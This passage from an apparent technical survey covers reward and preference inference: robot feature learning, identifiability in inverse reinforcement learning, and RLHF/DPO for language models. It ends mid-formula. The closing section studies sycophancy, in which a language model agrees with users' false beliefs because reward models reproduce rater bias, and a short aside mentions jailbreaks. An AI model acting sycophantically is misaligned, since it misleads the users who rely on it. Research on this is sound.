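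A suitable statistic can also separate the two people whom β does not distinguish. For the robot that is nearly certain that β = 0, one such statistic is the number of trips along the path the person used most. The person who always takes path 3 has a count of five out of five, which only 1.3 percent of the simulations match. The person who spread six trips evenly has a count of two, and every simulation reaches at least that. The first person is therefore too consistent to be choosing at random, and a designer should look for a missing feature.

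Another test of this kind, suggested earlier, is to check whether the person's choice depends on where they sit. The drawback of such tests is that someone has to think of the right statistic, whereas a robot can estimate β during a movement without anyone choosing what to test.

Posterior predictive checks also can't reject a wrong objective that predicts the data well. For example, the candidate objective that rewards both height and the laptop passes all the checks on the number of trips along each path. The checks also tend to pass models too easily, because they test a model on the data used to fit it. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* still recommends them for learning how a model is wrong.

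### Teaching the robot a missing feature

Once a robot has detected that a feature is missing, it can ask the person to teach it. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, designed a new kind of input for this purpose, the *feature trace*. To teach the robot about distance from a laptop, a person places its hand directly above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. The full method works as follows:

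1. When a person corrects the robot, estimate β. If it is above a threshold, update the weights as usual.
2. If it is below the threshold, ask the person for several feature traces.
3. Train a neural network to compute the new feature from raw data, such as the positions of the robot's joints and the objects around it.
4. Add the feature to the list with a weight of zero, then return to the original correction and use it to update the weights.

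Step 3 uses the Bradley–Terry formula for training, but compares feature values instead of rewards. In each trace, an earlier state should have a higher value than a later one. The starting states of different traces should have equal values, and so should the final states. A trace of 39 states, the average in the experiments, contains 741 pairs, so ten traces provide over 7,000 comparisons.

An alternative to using feature traces is to train a neural reward directly on demonstrations, so that it learns the missing feature from them. The researchers compared the two methods on three tasks, each with one unknown feature, and gave both the same number of human inputs. They measured error against the true reward at 10,000 positions of the arm, many of them far from the training data. Feature traces led to a more accurate reward at every amount of data, and accuracy improved steadily with more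 traces. The neural reward did not improve steadily with more demonstrations.

In a user study, 12 people taught features by dragging a simulated arm with a cursor. Their features were much closer to those taught by experts than to random ones. Rewards built from these features were also more accurate than neural rewards trained on experts' demonstrations with the real arm. However, experts still supplied the corrections that set the weights. Most participants had a technical background, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. In a kitchen, people would have to work out for themselves what the robot was missing, and might struggle to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort.

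In the cup example, a few traces leading away from the person would give the robot the feature it lacks. This works only if the raw data include the person's position and β is low enough for the robot to ask for traces. If the robot already believed that the person likes height and the laptop, it would never request one.

In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a person teaches the robot each feature separately in advance, and only then shows it how to combine them. This removes the need to check whether any hypothesis fits, but the person still has to think of every feature that matters.

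### Asking about features that people neglected

A robot can also have the right feature and fail to learn its weight. Someone who is concentrating on keeping a cup upright may pay little attention to the laptop, even though they care about it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, call such a feature underspecified, and model it by giving each feature its own rationality coefficient:

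P(path) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁ + β₂w₂φ₂ + …).

If β₂ is zero, every value of w₂ fits the demonstrations equally well. The robot can't tell whether the person is indifferent to the second feature or didn't attend to it. Fixing the length of the weight vector no longer solves the problem, because a small β₂ and a small w₂ have the same effect.

The method looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. It compares this variation with that in demonstrations by simulated people who do or don't attend to each feature, and finds the most probable set of neglected features. The robot then says, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations. When it fits the weights, it treats the new demonstrations as informative about the features it named and the old ones as informative about the rest.

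In simulations, this usually recovered the true reward with fewer extra demonstrations than asking about random features. The researchers also ran a study in which 12 people taught a real arm. The robot asked for demonstrations without any guidance, after showing its current behaviour, or after naming the neglected feature:

| Request | Change in normalised reward |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
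| Robot shows its current behaviour | −0.016 |
| Robot names the feature | +0.021 |

On this scale, 1 is the whole range of true rewards among the test paths, so the gain is small. It also depends on how the robot weighted the demonstrations. Without the special weighting, naming the feature led to a change of −0.017. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three kinds of request, the differences between them were no longer significant. Part of the benefit therefore comes from knowing what people were attending to, and the robot can reasonably assume that only if it has named the feature. Naming the feature didn't reduce people's workload, and only five of the 12 preferred it. The robot always named the correct feature, so the study didn't test the detection step.

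Asking for more demonstrations again relies on a person who has already had trouble demonstrating the feature. Later in 2026, Merker, Walker and Bobu, in *Asking Smarter Questions*, had the robot ask the person to compare two paths instead. The robot starts from a prior that keeps what it learned about the well-demonstrated features, is flat for the neglected ones, and is concentrated near zero for those it considers irrelevant. Choosing questions by information gain then leads it to ask about the neglected features, because most of the uncertainty is there. The robot can also tell the person which features to focus on.

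In simulations, the new prior raised the reward by an average of 13.0 percent after five questions and 11.3 percent after ten, compared with standard question selection. The largest gain in any setting was 30.8 percent. If the robot wrongly decided that a feature had been neglected, it discarded good information and started at a disadvantage. Telling people what to focus on helped at first, but with one neglected feature the benefit later declined. Answers about a single feature don't show how to balance it against the others.

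In a study of 12 people, the prior and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked better together. The researchers again gave the robot the correct list of neglected features. Explanations made the questions easier to answer and reduced workload, but people didn't significantly prefer them. One participant liked balancing the features themselves, and this balance is what the robot is trying to learn.

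Both methods require a list of features that includes the right one. In the cup example, the person takes path 3 every time, so height and laptop time never vary. A robot that relies on variation would infer that the person pays close attention to both, and would have nothing to ask. Minyoung Hwang and colleagues' *Masked IRL* (2025) combines demonstrations with instructions in ordinary language, so people can mention what matters to them without being asked.

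Merker and colleagues use a language model to shorten the list of features, though one could in principle suggest missing features instead. In their first paper, they prompt the model to mark a feature as unnecessary if its importance is unclear. This reduces the number of questions, and it saves computation because each extra feature doubles the number of possible sets of neglected features. But unnecessary features did little harm in Milli and colleagues' simulations, so a robot that can ask a few more questions should probably keep the doubtful features.

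## What behaviour can identify and how errors spread, 2016 to 2026

Asking better questions gets a robot more informative data, but some objectives lead to exactly the same behaviour, and the robot can't tell those apart even with unlimited data. An objective is *identifiable* from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would be enough to determine it, apart from harmless differences such as a change of units. What is identifiable depends on the behavioural model, and no such model is exactly right. Since 2016, researchers have worked out what can be identified under each standard model if it is true, and how wrong the inferred objective can be if it isn't.

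### Two kinds of ambiguity

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate ambiguity that an experiment could remove from harmless ambiguity, which they call *representational*. Adding a constant to every state's reward, or multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are therefore equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They also classify constant rewards as representational ambiguity, because no experiment on a perfect optimiser can rule them out.

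The other kind is *experimental*, and arises when an environment gives the agent no chance to reveal a preference. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest route to square x. It may want only x, or it may also get a smaller reward from square y and pass through y when that doesn't lengthen the route. Moving the walls can distinguish these possibilities. In one new maze, the agent's route shows that y is rewarding. In another, the agent heads for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, which shows the relative size of the two rewards.

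An experimenter who could set the transition probabilities at will would need very few experiments:

1. Pair up the states. In each one, let the agent either stay or switch to the other member of the pair. Keep the preferred states and repeat until only the best is left, then find the worst in the same way.
2. In every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α.
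3. Adjust α for each state by repeated halving until the agent is almost indifferent. On a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best, the state's reward is 1 − α.

Each experiment tests all the states at once, so 1,000 states take about 27 experiments for an accuracy of 0.01. Real experimenters have less control and may only be able to move walls. Amin and Singh propose a method for this case, which is to choose each new maze to eliminate as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible. They tested it on a 10 by 10 grid with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. The best result from any single maze was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square.

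### Changes that leave the ranking alone

Amin and Singh's rewards depend only on the state. If a reward can also depend on the move, there are more ways to change it without affecting behaviour. The best known is *potential shaping*. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and replace the reward for moving from s to s′ by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Take the sentry who can stay put or cross between posts A and B, with γ = 0.9. Suppose the sentry earns 1 for each step spent staying at B and nothing otherwise. Setting Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = −20 gives:

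| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at A | 0 | 0 |
| Cross from A to B | 0 | −18 |
| Stay at B | 1 | 3 |
| Cross from B to A | 0 | 20 |

Under the rewards in the last column, crossing from A to B and staying there is worth −18 + 0.9 × 3/(1 − 0.9) = 9, the same as before, even though those rewards seem to describe someone who hates going to B and loves leaving it. Pacing back and forth from A is still worth 0. When the rewards along any path are added up, all the potentials cancel except the first, so every policy's total changes by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, and the ranking of policies stays the same. The correction term in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning has the same form.

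The other change, *redistribution over next states*, matters when an action has uncertain results. Suppose the yard is icy, and an attempt to cross it succeeds 80 percent of the time. A reward of 1 for crossing and 0 for slipping back averages 0.8, and so does a reward of 0 for crossing and 4 for slipping back. A person who cares about expected total reward would behave the same way under both, even though they reward opposite outcomes.

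### What noisy behaviour determines

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that choices that follow the Boltzmann rule or the causal entropy model determine the reward up to exactly these two changes. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by these changes and a positive rescaling. So if the behavioural model is right, unlimited data reveal how the person would rank every policy in that environment. Mistakes are informative here, as they are in comparisons, so the behaviour of a perfect optimiser reveals only which policies are best.

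Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give an explicit formula for the rewards that remain possible under the causal entropy model. Let π be the observed policy, λ the weight on entropy, and v any function at all that gives each state a number. Then

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) − γ Σ T(s, a, s′)v(s′) + v(s)

is the one reward for which π is the best policy and v the value function. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk unknown numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1), because the probabilities in each state add up to one. The missing n numbers are the values v(s). Behaviour mixes what a person gets now with what they expect later, and one environment can't separate the two.

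A fixed deadline can help identify the reward. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies tasks with a set number of steps and a reward that doesn't change over time. If each action has only one possible result, the relative probabilities of two paths from the same starting point give the exact difference in how much the person values them. Recovering the reward for each separate action also requires enough variety among the paths. For example, if a person always alternates between two rooms, adding 1 to the reward for every visit to the first and subtracting 1/γ for every visit to the second doesn't change their behaviour.

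In random environments, even preferences between whole paths can be impossible to infer from behaviour. Kim and colleagues describe an extreme case in which every action leads to a completely random state. The person can't influence where they end up, so they choose actions at random, and nobody can tell from those choices which state they like.

### One environment cannot reject every reward

The formula from Cao and colleagues also shows when a method can detect that no reward fits. With λ = 1 and v set to zero everywhere, it gives log π(a | s), the reward from the classification method described earlier, which fits any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. The Boltzmann rule with ordinary Q-values can also fit any such policy because, as Skalse and Abate point out, the policy follows the rule for some set of Q-values, and every set of Q-values comes from some reward.

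A method that allows every possible reward can therefore never conclude from one environment that no reward fits, so a good fit is not evidence that the behavioural model is right. In Armstrong and Mindermann's result, any reward fits because the planner can be anything, whereas here the planner is fixed and only the reward can vary.

Restricting the rewards makes rejection possible. Cao and colleagues derive the exact condition under which behaviour fits a reward that depends only on the state. For the sentry, the chance of being at B after the next move must be the same from either post, because the reward for the current post is the same whichever move the sentry makes. No state reward fits a sentry who crosses 90 percent of the time from both posts, since the chance of being at B next is 90 percent from A but 10 percent from B. If the chance is the same from both posts and equals p, the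 reward for being at B exceeds that for being at A by log(p/(1 − p))/γ when λ = 1, so the restriction also makes the reward identifiable up to a constant.

Another way is to use more environments. Cao and colleagues prove that if people with the same reward act under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, the data either determine the reward up to a constant or show that no reward fits both. Suppose the sentry with the original reward in the table follows the causal entropy model with λ = 1:

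| Discount factor | Chance of being at B next, from A | Chance of being at B next, from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only the next move counts) | 50% | 73% |
| 0.9 | 67% | 84% |

The two percentages in each column differ because a patient sentry also considers how much better its future would be from B. That advantage is the same wherever the sentry is standing, so it must raise the log odds of being at B by the same amount in both columns, here 0.69. If patience had instead lowered the last figure from 73 to 60 percent, no reward, however complicated, could have explained all four numbers.

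Larger problems allow more of these checks. With ten states and four actions, two suitable environments give 60 independent observations about a reward with 39 unknowns, not counting the constant. That leaves 21 conditions that a mistaken model could violate. But a violation doesn't show which assumption failed. The person may want something that the states don't record, or may discount differently than the analyst assumed.

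In the cup example, the person's move to the other side of the table was so informative for the same reason. The person's choices changed while the robot's inputs stayed the same, and no single reward predicts that.

### What a wrong model recovers

All these results assume that the behavioural model is correct. To study what happens when it isn't, Skalse and Abate use two functions. The machine's model, f, turns a reward into the behaviour that the machine expects. The true process, g, turns a reward into what the person really does. If the person's reward is R\* and the machine has unlimited data, it will settle on some reward R_h for which

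f(R_h) = g(R\*).

The model f is robust to the error if R_h is always close enough to R\*. Skalse and Abate's 2023 paper uses two standards of closeness. The weaker requires both rewards to have the same best policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies identically.

| Machine's model | When the best policies are right | When the whole ranking is right |
|---|---|---|
| The person is always optimal | Only if the model is correct and the data show every optimal action | Never guaranteed |
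| Boltzmann rule | Whenever the person does the best things most often, and everything else sometimes | Only if nothing but β is wrong |
| Causal entropy | In some further cases that have no simple description | Only if nothing but the weight on entropy is wrong |

Skalse and Abate correctly conclude that the Boltzmann rule is much more robust than the assumption of optimality, but the guarantee in the second column is modest. The Boltzmann rule gives the highest Q-value to the person's most common action in each state. Following the recovered reward in the same environment therefore amounts to copying that action, which a machine could do without inferring anything. The guarantee also doesn't hold for biases that change the most common action, as when a procrastinator relaxes on most days or a naive walker who prefers the vegetarian café regularly goes into the donut shop.

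None of the models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even by the weaker standard. For example, suppose the sentry wants to be at B and discounts at 0.8, but the machine assumes 0.9. Both reward columns are consistent with the sentry going to B and staying there, so the machine may infer the shaped rewards. If it also plans with 0.9, the two errors cancel and it goes to B. If an engineer then corrects the discount factor to 0.8, crossing to B is worth −18 + 0.8 × 3/(1 − 0.8) = −6, so the machine stays at A.

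So a wrong discount factor may do no harm while the machine stays in the same environment and keeps using the same wrong value, but it may become harmful if either changes. Skalse and Abate find the result surprising because researchers usually choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. In practice, a method that favours small rewards would probably not return the shaped column. Skalse and Abate also note that restricting the possible rewards can remove the problem. For instance, if only one transition has a reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are best.

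### Why ordinary distance misleads

A yes-or-no standard can't distinguish a small error from a disastrous one, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how far apart two rewards are. Ordinary distance, the square root of the summed squared differences, is a poor measure because it doesn't reflect how the rewards rank policies. The two columns in the sentry's table are about 27 apart, even though they rank all policies identically at γ = 0.9. The original column and its exact opposite, which punishes staying at B, are only 2 apart.

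They use a measure called STARC, which Skalse and other colleagues had introduced in 2023. In words, it works as follows:

1. For each reward, consider all the rewards that potential shaping and redistribution could turn it into, and take the smallest.
2. Rescale the result to length 1, unless it is zero.
3. Take half the ordinary distance between the two results.

A STARC distance of 0 means the two rewards rank all policies identically, and a distance of 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of rewards have a distance close to 0.5, which means they are largely unrelated. The distance also sets upper and lower limits on the worst loss from optimising one reward when the other is correct. This loss is measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst returns possible under the correct reward.

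By this measure, the recovered reward can be at least 0.5 away from the true one, however slightly the assumed discount factor differs from the correct one. This is again due to potential shaping, because the theorem doesn't limit the size of the potential. If the correct factor in the sentry example were 0.89 instead of 0.8, a potential of −90 at B would be enough to keep the machine at A. This sensitivity matters because estimates of how people discount the future vary considerably, and the theorem covers any model that is unaffected by potential shaping. It is not yet known whether something similar holds for hyperbolic discounting.

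The same happens with transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid whose edges wrap around, where a person who steps right is equally likely to land straight ahead, up and to the right, or down and to the right. One reward might give 1 for each of these moves, while another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so the person's behaviour on this grid can't distinguish them. If the person never slipped, stepping right would earn 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

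The 2024 paper's most general result applies to continuous behavioural models, in which small changes in the reward cause small changes in behaviour. The Boltzmann and causal entropy models are examples. In any such model, some pairs of rewards are almost opposite by the STARC measure but lead to almost identical behaviour. The simplest examples are tiny rewards, because someone who stands to gain or lose a thousandth of a unit chooses nearly at random, whichever option the reward favours. Requiring every reward to have the same length doesn't rule out such pairs, because potential shaping can account for nearly all of the length and leave the meaningful part tiny.

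This describes people whose behaviour barely depends on what they want, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. If the analyst could assume that the part of the reward left after step 1 is neither very small nor very large, similar behaviour would again imply similar rewards. But that assumption needs justification, and behaviour that looks nearly random may just be hard to interpret.

### A more favourable bound

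A choice between two options shows how small biases can cause unlimited errors in some cases and only proportional ones in others, as Hong, Bhatia and Dragan found in their 2022 paper. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, a machine that sees someone choose A with frequency p infers that A is better by log(p/(1 − p)). Suppose that a slight bias changes p:

| Frequency of A without the bias | Frequency with the bias | Inferred advantage of A | Ordinary error | STARC distance |
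|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 71% | 0.85 becomes 0.90 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 50.5% | 49.5% | 0.02 becomes −0.02 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 99.99% | 6.9 becomes 9.2 | 2.3 | 0 |

The ordinary error is largest in the last row, where the bias changes behaviour least, and it grows without limit as the mistake becomes rarer. A proportional bound therefore needs an assumption that excludes such cases. *Strong log-concavity* does this by requiring the likelihood to curve sharply around its peak. For two options, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing one of them. This is 0.25 when p is 50 percent and about 0.001 when p is 99.9 percent. If the curvature never falls below m, a change of δ in the choice frequency moves the inferred advantage by at most δ/m.

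Skalse and Abate object to three features of Hong and colleagues' analysis. It measures error by ordinary distance, which they consider misleading. It also assumes that a single reward fits the data best, although potential shaping alone usually means that many fit equally well, and it leaves open whether to expect strong log-concavity in typical problems. They add that Hong and colleagues acknowledge these limitations.

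The first objection also applies to STARC. STARC scores the middle row as a total failure because the machine will now always choose B, but the person loses only 0.02 each time, which the ordinary error reflects better. The STARC score would be more appropriate if the machine later used the reward where the stakes were much higher.

Whether the second objection applies depends on the hypothesis space. A robot that learns weights for three well-chosen features from varied demonstrations may well have a unique best fit, but a neural network that can represent any reward will not have one unless something else narrows the choice. Stability is therefore another advantage of a small space, though it is still more likely to lack the intended objective.

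Skalse and Abate's theorems assume that the true reward is among the candidates the machine considers, so they don't cover cases where it is missing. They also assume that the machine never encounters behaviour its model rules out. This second assumption lets the theorems apply to any algorithm, but it excludes the cases in which a machine could detect that no candidate fits. For the cases the theorems do cover, Skalse and Abate conclude that guaranteeing accurate inferences about real people may be prohibitively difficult. They recommend examining learned rewards carefully, combining behaviour with other evidence, and planning as if the reward might be wrong.

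### Returning every reward that fits

The data usually fit many rewards, and a method can return all of them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine and extend the results above. They credit Alberto Maria Metelli and colleagues with working out how much data such an analysis needs, including in environments with constraints. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a version of Cao and colleagues' formula for tasks with a deadline, where the policy and the reward can both change at each step. For a given policy, the formula is linear in the unknown values, so a computer can search the whole set of possible rewards efficiently. The method then narrows the set with priors that favour simple rewards, meaning sparse or low-rank ones.

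An analyst who keeps the whole set of rewards can see which predictions the data support. Suppose the analyst has observed the sentry only at γ = 0.9 and wants to predict its behaviour at γ = 0. The chance of staying at A could be anything, depending on v. But every reward in the set implies that the log odds of being at B next will be exactly 1 higher from B than from A. This prediction doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of reward, and if it is wrong, every reward in the set is ruled out.

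An analyst can also allow for a person who isn't optimal, by including every reward under which the person's policy falls short of the best one by at most a tolerance ε. If rewards depend only on the state, the sentry who paces forever between A and B is optimal only if both posts have the same reward. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the two rewards can differ by up to 0.21. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) instead assumes that the shortfall fades as the person practises.

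Constant rewards always belong to this set, and a large enough tolerance admits every reward, so the set is uninformative unless the analyst excludes constant rewards and limits the tolerance. Suppose the analyst has independent reason to think that one post is better than the other by at least 0.5. No state reward then fits until the tolerance reaches about 2.4. The smallest tolerance that admits any reward measures absolute fit, which a posterior doesn't provide. In this case, a sentry whose reward depended only on the post would give up about half of everything at stake by pacing, so the sentry more plausibly wants something else, such as to patrol.

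## Reward inference for language models, 2022 to 2026

Companies train language models partly on people's judgements of their answers, and this training is a form of preference inference. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe it as a Markov decision process in which only the reward is unknown and has to be learned from data. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word) to it. The transitions are therefore known exactly, which removes one source of error discussed in the previous section.

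### From comparisons to a trained model

OpenAI made the standard procedure well known in 2022 with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that it had trained to follow instructions. The procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has three stages:

1. Train the model to imitate good answers written by people.
2. Show raters pairs of answers to the same prompt, and fit a neural network, the *reward model*, to their choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, as Christiano and colleagues did with video clips.
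3. Use reinforcement learning to raise the score that the reward model gives, with a penalty for moving away from the model that came out of stage 1.

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write the last stage as choosing, for each prompt x, the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y is the answer, π_ref is the starting model and λ sets the size of the penalty. (Papers in this field usually write β for λ, but β here is the rationality coefficient.)

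Training a reward model involves the same four parts as every other inference method. The human data are choices between two answers. The hypothesis space is every scoring function that the reward network can compute from a prompt and an answer. The behavioural model is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the same rewards for every rater, and the inference rule is maximum likelihood. Realizability then requires that the network can compute a single function that gives the right choice probabilities for every pair and every rater. Developers can check how well the reward model predicts choices it wasn't trained on, but a poor result doesn't show whether the raters were careless, disagreed with each other, or cared about something the network can't represent.

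### The policy as a hypothesis

For a fixed reward, the last stage has an exact solution:

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers. To see why, take logarithms, which gives

r(x, y) = λ log[π\*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + λ log Z(x).

Substituting this for r turns the objective into λ log Z(x) − λ KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π\*.

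Nobody can compute Z(x), because the number of possible answers is astronomical. In 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford noticed that nobody has to. Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when a rater compares two of them. The probability that the rater prefers A to B becomes

σ(λ log[π(A | x)/π_ref(A | x)] − λ log[π(B | x)/π_ref(B | x)]).

Their method, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), adjusts the language model itself to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under this formula. It needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Each setting of the language model's parameters is now a hypothesis about what raters want, and λ log(π/π_ref) is the model's *implicit reward*. If training changes the model's odds of producing A rather than B from 1:1 to 3:1, the implicit reward predicts that raters prefer A 75 percent of the time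 when λ is 1, but only 53 percent when λ is 0.1.

### What a limited model can express

The exact solution assumes that π can be any distribution over answers. A real model has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are pairs of prompts and answers, so most reward functions are not the implicit reward of any setting. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what the method finds when the true reward is one of these. With unlimited data, it picks the implicit reward that minimises

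Σ n(A, B) × KL(true chance of preferring A to B ‖ predicted chance), summed over pairs,

where n(A, B) is how often raters compared that pair. This is the convergence to the closest candidate described earlier for Bayesian inference, except that the designer's choice of pairs now helps decide which candidate counts as closest.

Gopalan and colleagues prove that the result can reverse a preference, using a prompt with three answers. Let the true rewards of A, B and C be 1, 2 and 0, so B is best. The model has a single adjustable number, θ, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. It can't make A more likely without making B less likely. With λ = 1 and unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, the outcome depends on which pairs the raters saw:

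| Relative number of comparisons (A–B, A–C, B–C) | Implicit rewards of A, B, C | Probabilities of A, B, C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0, 0, 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.00 |
| 1, 1, 1 | −0.43, 0.43, 0 | 21%, 48%, 31% | 1.17 |
| 1, 10, 1 | 0.40, −0.40, 0 | 47%, 21%, 32% | 0.90 |
| Only A–C | 1, −1, 0 | 67%, 9%, 24% | 0.85 |

In the last row, raters correctly preferred A to C 73 percent of the time. The model learned this perfectly, which unavoidably lowered B. The reversal begins once raters compare A with C about 3.6 times as often as each of the other pairs. Reinforcement learning with the true reward would instead raise B to 66 percent in the same one-parameter model, giving an average reward of 1.42.

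That contrast makes reinforcement learning look better than it is, because it assumes a perfect reward model. A reward network that couldn't express the true reward would also learn the closest function it could, with closeness weighted by the same counts. The two-stage method's advantage is that the reward model can be more flexible than the policy.

To repair DPO, Gopalan and colleagues add an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each answer, and allow only adjustments that, to a first approximation, would not change what reinforcement learning does. In the example, the true rewards (1, 2, 0) equal (−0.5, 0.5, 0) plus (1.5, 1.5, 0). The second part raises A and B equally, which has no effect on how reinforcement learning would change this model near its starting point. The added numbers can therefore account for the second part, leaving the first, which correctly favours B however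 often raters compared each pair. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 25 percent of the questions in a broad knowledge test correctly before training. After training on general preference data, it answered 27 percent correctly with ordinary DPO and 39 percent with this method. The result fits the theory, though the extra numbers might help for other reasons. The method still assumes that one true reward generated all the comparisons.

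### When the two methods agree

DPO's popularity rests partly on the claim that it optimises the same objective as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that this holds only if the starting model is good enough. For every pair in the data, they require

log[π_ref(preferred answer)/π_ref(other answer)] > −(difference in true reward)/λ.

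Suppose the starting model gives the preferred answer a probability of 2 percent and the rejected answer 40 percent. The left side is −3.0. If the reward difference is 1 and λ is 0.5, the right side is −2, so the condition fails. Training to the optimum raises the log odds by 2, to −1.0, so the rejected answer is still 2.7 times as likely as the preferred one. DPO can therefore reduce its loss steadily and still produce a model that gives the rejected answer a higher probability.

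But the exact solution for reinforcement learning gives the same −1.0, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. When the policy can be any distribution and the comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry formula, DPO and reinforcement learning have the same optimum whether or not the condition holds. That optimum puts the preferred answer first only when the condition holds, which in this example requires λ to be below 0.33. Yang and colleagues also argue that DPO's training signal weakens as the model moves away from its starting point, so in practice it may stall before it reaches the optimum. They propose adding a constraint that makes the model favour the preferred answer.

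DPO and reinforcement learning can produce different models when the comparisons leave out some answers. Zeng and colleagues describe a starting model that gives each of two answers with probability one half and never gives a third. Raters have compared only the first two, and always preferred the first. DPO's loss is lowest when the second answer has a probability of zero, however the rest is divided between the other two, so the trained model may often give the third answer. The penalty in reinforcement learning prevents this, because it becomes infinite if the trained model can give an answer that the starting model never gives. In one comparison they report, GPT-4 preferred answers from models trained with reinforcement learning in 42 percent of cases and answers from models trained with DPO in 30 percent, and the rest were ties.

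### Raters with different aims

Neither method helps if no single reward describes the raters. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's tastes, expertise or instructions. They prove that fitting a single reward to preference data with hidden context amounts to ranking the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others.

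The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model predicts the same number of wins for each option as it actually had. If raters compare every pair equally often, a higher reward means more predicted wins, so the option that wins most gets the highest reward.

Suppose that 60 percent of raters judge by helpfulness and 40 percent by safety. They rank three answers to a question about mixing medicines: a detailed one, a cautious one and a refusal. The raters who judge by helpfulness put the detailed answer first, then the cautious one, then the refusal. Those who judge by safety put the cautious answer first, then the refusal, then the detailed one.

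| Pair | Raters who prefer the first | Prediction of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed or cautious | 60% | 42% |
| Detailed or refusal | 60% | 78% |
| Cautious or refusal | 100% | 82% |

The detailed answer wins 60 percent of its comparisons, the cautious one 70 percent and the refusal 20 percent. Their fitted rewards are 0, 0.30 and −1.24 respectively, which put the cautious answer first, the detailed one second and the refusal last, a ranking that no rater holds. Most raters prefer the detailed answer to both of the others, but the cautious answer comes first because every rater prefers it to the refusal.

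The cautious answer is arguably a compromise, since both groups rank it first or second, but it won only because the comparisons included refusals. Without them, the detailed answer would have won by 60 to 40. Whoever chooses which answers to compare therefore helps settle the disagreement between the groups, perhaps without knowing that they disagree.

The predictions in the table are wrong by 18 percentage points for every pair, so a designer who checked the residuals would notice a problem. This is harder with real prompts, because few pairs receive many ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead estimate a distribution of rewards for each answer. A wide distribution suggests that hidden context matters, and the system can avoid answers that some raters might score very low. In their experiments with data that mixed judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, avoiding such answers made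 a model less vulnerable to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around its safety training.

Another option is to drop the single reward. Zeng and colleagues describe *Nash learning from human feedback*, which directly fits the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another, then looks for a policy whose answers would be preferred at least half the time against any other policy's. In the medicine example, without the penalty for moving away from the starting model, that policy always gives the detailed answer. Because this method can fit the raters' choices exactly, it follows the majority, while the Borda count favours the compromise. The comparisons can't determine which result is right, since that depends on how to weigh one group against another.

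### Sycophancy and misfit

A language model is sycophantic when it agrees with a user's false belief instead of correcting it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) ask whether sycophancy comes from the raters or from how the reward model summarises their choices. For a given prompt, they define the raters' bias, B, as the average log odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. If the Bradley–Terry model is right, the learned reward is on average exactly B higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones, so the reward model reproduces the raters' bias. Optimising the language model for this reward then makes it more sycophantic whenever B is positive, at least while the optimisation is weak.

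If the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, they prove only that

average reward gap ≥ B − ε/[δ(1 − δ)].

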